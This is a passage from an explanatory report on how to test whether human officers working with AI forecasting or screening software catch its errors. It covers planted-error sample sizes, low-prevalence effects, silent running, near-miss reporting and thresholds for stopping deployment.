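Large trials in ordinary working conditions are possible. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening by AI-supported readers or by the standard two readers. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard readers, and the reading workload was 44% lower. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which reveal what both the readers and the AI had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI-supported readers found more cancers without missing more.

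MASAI compared a new way of working with the old one and had no group in which the AI read alone. It is therefore good evidence that the new arrangement is better, but it does not show synergy. Most trials are much weaker. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises a review of 39 randomised trials of AI-assisted medical tools, in which 30 favoured the tool but only eight had a low risk of bias.

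### How many errors a test needs

To judge whether officers are a useful check, testers need to know what share of the software's errors they catch. The number of errors needed to estimate that share is

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

where p is the true share caught, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. Nobody knows p beforehand, so testers use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 96. If officers caught 58 of 96 errors, the true share would probably lie between 51% and 70%.

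Ninety-six errors may not sound like many, but good software rarely makes one:

| Share of cases the AI gets wrong | Ordinary cases needed to see 96 errors | Checking time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 32 hours |
| 1% | 9,600 | 320 hours |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 3,200 hours |

If the software gets 1% of its forecasts wrong, the officers would need 40 eight-hour shifts to review enough errors to estimate how often they notice them. This takes even longer with more accurate software, so testers have to plant errors. With 96 wrong forecasts among 384 right ones, the same estimate takes 16 hours.

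The figure of 96 errors also assumes that every result is independent, but some officers are better than others. Suppose each officer judges eight wrong forecasts, and the results of any one officer have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction multiplies the number of errors by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.7. The test then needs 163 errors instead of 96, and 21 officers instead of 12. A city with only six duty officers can still test them, but it will learn only about those six, not their replacements.

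#### Converting the score back to real conditions

Planting errors makes the raw score misleading. Suppose officers in this test follow 97% of the correct forecasts and catch 60% of the wrong ones. The first column below shows their accuracy in the test, and the second applies the same two rates to software that is wrong 1% of the time.

| | In the test (AI wrong on 20%) | In real use (AI wrong on 1%) |
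|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| Officers with AI | 89.6% | 96.6% |

The officers appear to improve on the software by almost ten points, but in real use they would make its results worse, because in every 1,000 forecasts they would catch six errors and reject about thirty correct forecasts.

So the test must also measure how often officers reject correct forecasts, which planted errors can't show. With software this accurate, officers who catch 60% of its errors break even only if they reject no more than about 0.6% of its correct forecasts. Estimating a rate that low to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 3,700 correct forecasts, far more than the 384 in the test. A city that can't run a test that large can still use a few hundred correct forecasts to rule out a bad arrangement, such as one where officers reject 3% of them, but it can't confirm a good one.

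### When people expect the planted errors

People find things more easily when they expect them to be there. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. Real targets are often rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts them well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. An officer who finds errors in one forecast in five will probably look harder than one who finds them in one in a hundred.

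Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured the effect of planting targets. Students searched 250 screens of Ls for a letter T, which appeared on a tenth of the screens. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens, each containing a T and followed by feedback. This raised the share of screens with a T to 25%, and these students found more of the original Ts.

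In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and planting helped most with the letter the researchers planted more often. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because they believed targets were common, and that feedback alone did not explain it. If this applies to forecasts, a test that plants mostly stuck gauges will show how well officers find stuck gauges when they expect them, but it may show little about whether they would spot a faulty rainfall map six months later. Finding a letter is simpler than doubting a forecast, though, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

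Airports in many countries permanently plant errors by projecting images of guns or explosives into scans of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the scanner immediately reveals that it was false. A city could do the same, and if planting keeps people alert, the catch rate from its test would be more likely to hold. The software would have to reveal each planted forecast before anyone acted on it, because setting off the sirens for a fake flood would be worse than not testing at all. Planting could also make officers too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets in an earlier experiment raised false alarms along with detection, although Becker and colleagues saw no such rise. If the software is very accurate, even a small rise in false alarms could cancel the benefit of planting.

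Testers can plant errors at different rates to help check whether officers catch more of them when they expect them. If 20% of one group's cases contain errors and 2% of another's do, and both groups catch about the same share, expectation probably doesn't explain the result. The second group would have to review 4,800 cases to encounter 96 errors, which is a lot of work but half of what ordinary cases would require.

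Choosing which errors to plant is just as difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that none found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. It is unknown whether the planted errors resemble those in real papers. But people also find it hard to notice missing information, and the Minab record was wrong because an update was missing. Testers should therefore omit information, such as a gauge reading or a blocked road, as well as alter numbers, and they should take as many errors as they can from real failures.

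### Crises that nobody can sample

Planted errors must be placed in realistic cases, and there are hardly any for rare crises. Suppose a city has a dangerous flood every two years and its software gets one in ten of them wrong. The city would see one such error every twenty years, so collecting 96 would take 1,920 years. A hundred similar cities pooling their records would still need about 19 years, and by then they would have replaced the software and most of the staff. Crises between nuclear powers offer no comparable set of records to pool.

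Organisations have to use substitutes, each of which leaves something unproved:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises with real staff | Whether people can find information, reach each other and take over in time | How they behave when lives are at stake and nobody has told them to expect an emergency |
| Simulations | How the system handles thousands of invented storms, including some worse than any on record | Whether the invented storms and people resemble real ones |
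| Near-miss reports | Which errors occur in real work, and how someone caught them | How common they are, and which ones nobody noticed |
| Running the AI silently | How accurate the AI is on real cases as they arrive | What people would do with its advice |

In silent running, the AI processes real cases but the people deciding don't see its output. *AI as an intervention* recommends this as a step before costly randomised trials. A British hospital service described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* ran its software this way, and used the results to adjust settings and prepare a safety case. Hiding the output removed any risk of automation bias during the evaluation, so the evaluation couldn't measure that bias. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent use can test accuracy and speed but can't directly establish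 that the software saves anyone time.

Silent running therefore provides two of the three scores, people alone and the AI alone, from real work and at little risk, but it never provides the score for people and the AI together. On a flood desk, a year of silent running may also consist mostly of nights without flooding.

The National Academies want a repository for near misses, where users record any erroneous, unusual or unexpected behaviour by an AI system. The incident with the Chinese ship would belong there. These reports are a good source of errors to plant in tests, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. If a city receives ten reports one year and thirty the next, the software may have got worse or the staff may have become more willing to report.

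The committee considered simulation suitable for basic research but thought that a test without real-world uncertainty would miss something critical. It suggested using disaster management as a stand-in for military operations and studying it in "living labs", meaning research in real working settings. Such studies would be useful for cities as well, because ordinary storms are frequent and staff handle them with the same screens and phones they would use in a disaster.

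The substitutes are stronger in combination. Silent running can measure how often the software makes errors, near-miss reports can show what kinds of errors occur, and an exercise with those errors planted can measure how often people catch them. Combining these results still requires assuming that people will act in a disaster as they did in the exercise, and that the disaster will resemble the cases on record. Testing beforehand cannot remove either assumption, so a city has good reason to begin with actions it can reverse.

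### Why one comparison isn't enough

Suppose a team outperforms both the officers and the software in a city's trial. Ferrario and colleagues argue that this result, which they call complementarity and other researchers often call synergy, is too narrow to show that the team is reliable. If a person is right 40% of the time and an AI 45%, a team that is right 50% of the time has synergy, but on yes-or-no questions it does no better than a coin toss. A team with a good average can also do badly in a particular neighbourhood. The score describes past cases, so an officer can't use it to decide whom to believe in a new one. And if the AI never makes a mistake, the team can't outperform it, so synergy is impossible even though a team that always follows the AI would be perfectly reliable.

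They start instead from the position of a third party, such as a resident who has to decide whether to accept an evacuation order. On their view, which they take from a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, the resident is justified in accepting it if a reliable process produced it. Synergy in past cases is one piece of evidence about that process. They sort the evidence into three families:

- how the team performs, including its patterns of error, its results for different groups and its stability over time
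- whether the process meets the standards of its field, for example by predicting the right thing and having passed tests in the conditions of intended use
- the practices around it, such as training, monitoring, incident reports and control of updates

One example is a forensic examiner who uses software to help compare voices on recordings. The examiner and the software usually agree, and combining them improves the result only slightly. Every extra check also takes scarce time and has to stand up in court. The laboratory can still be reliable because it uses the software only in conditions where it has worked, reviews its examiners' work and tests their proficiency.

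To weigh a gain against its cost, Ferrario and colleagues define

net gain = (loss of the better one alone − loss of the team) − λ × c

where c is the cost of working together, for instance in staff hours, and λ is the smallest improvement per hour that an organisation considers worthwhile. In the earlier example of a thousand evenings, the AI's mistakes cost $252 million alone and $218 million with an anxious officer. If officers alone would do worse than the AI, the gain is $34 million. At eight hours an evening the officers spend 8,000 hours, so each hour avoids $4,250 of harm. A city that set λ at $300 would keep them. If the gain were only $1 million, each hour would avoid $125 and the same city would do better to use the officers elsewhere. Choosing λ is a judgement about what else those hours could achieve, so Ferrario and colleagues want organisations to publish the figure and explain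 how they chose it.

Ferrario and colleagues don't provide a way to weigh the three families against each other, which suppliers could exploit. A supplier might have excellent documents, a training plan and an incident hotline, but a team that misses most of the software's errors. Training and monitoring are valuable because they improve decisions, so a bad result in a sound trial should outweigh good paperwork. Ferrario and colleagues also advise regulators not to make synergy a legal target, since organisations would then focus on improving one relative number. A regulator could avoid this by requiring all three scores to be public without requiring the team's to be the best.

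#### Measures of how a team works

Researchers have also proposed measuring how a team reaches its results. Kulveit and colleagues add measures of effects on people, such as learning, mental effort and a sense of control, and of how well the team cooperates, such as how quickly it clears up a misunderstanding. Gonzalez and colleagues want to track the balance of workload and the share of errors a team recovers from. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats two quantities as decisive: how strongly the person's errors correlate with the AI's, and how well each one's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

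A city can't track everything, and officers' behaviour is harder to misread than their answers to a questionnaire about trust. An officer who ticks "I trust this system" may trust it just as much when it is wrong. In 2021 the National Academies committee found a growing number of competing ways to measure trust and understanding, and wanted research on whether they were valid. A city can instead measure how many minutes an officer needs to take over after the software fails, and what share of wrong forecasts somebody corrects before anyone acts. Both directly affect what happens to residents.

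### Results that should stop deployment

The buyer should decide before the trial which results would stop the purchase. Afterwards it will have spent money and made promises, which can make stopping harder, as the army's experience with the Patriot's controls shows. The buyer should also judge by the pessimistic end of each estimate. If officers need to catch 55% of errors to break even and they catch 60% of 96 errors in the trial, the true rate could be as low as 50%, so the trial hasn't shown that they are a useful check.

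| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence now available | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide better with the AI than without it | Random assignment of real users, scored by harm | Many experiments show an average gain; few trials are as strong as MASAI | No gain, or fewer small errors and more serious ones |
| The team does better than the AI alone | All three scores on the same cases | On average, teams do worse than the better of the two | The AI alone does less harm, and no legal or moral reason justifies the difference |
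| Staff catch the AI's errors | About 96 planted errors or more, at several rates, and thousands of right answers | Mostly laboratory tests, often with low catch rates | A catch rate that could be below break-even at the AI's real error rate |
| The chain of reporting stops false claims | False claims planted at the bottom and followed upwards | Accounts of single cases, with no count of failures | A planted claim reaches the person who orders action, with its source hidden |
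| Performance lasts | Repeat tests after updates and after months of use | Little; two colonoscopy studies point in different directions | A fall beyond a limit set in advance, or updates that arrive faster than anyone can test them |
| The gains don't hide a loss for one group | Separate results for each group or neighbourhood | Rarely part of the published averages | One group ends up in more danger, and nobody with authority has openly accepted that |
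| The team will cope with a rare crisis | Silent running, near-miss reports and unannounced exercises together | No direct test | Staff can't take over in the time available when the software fails |
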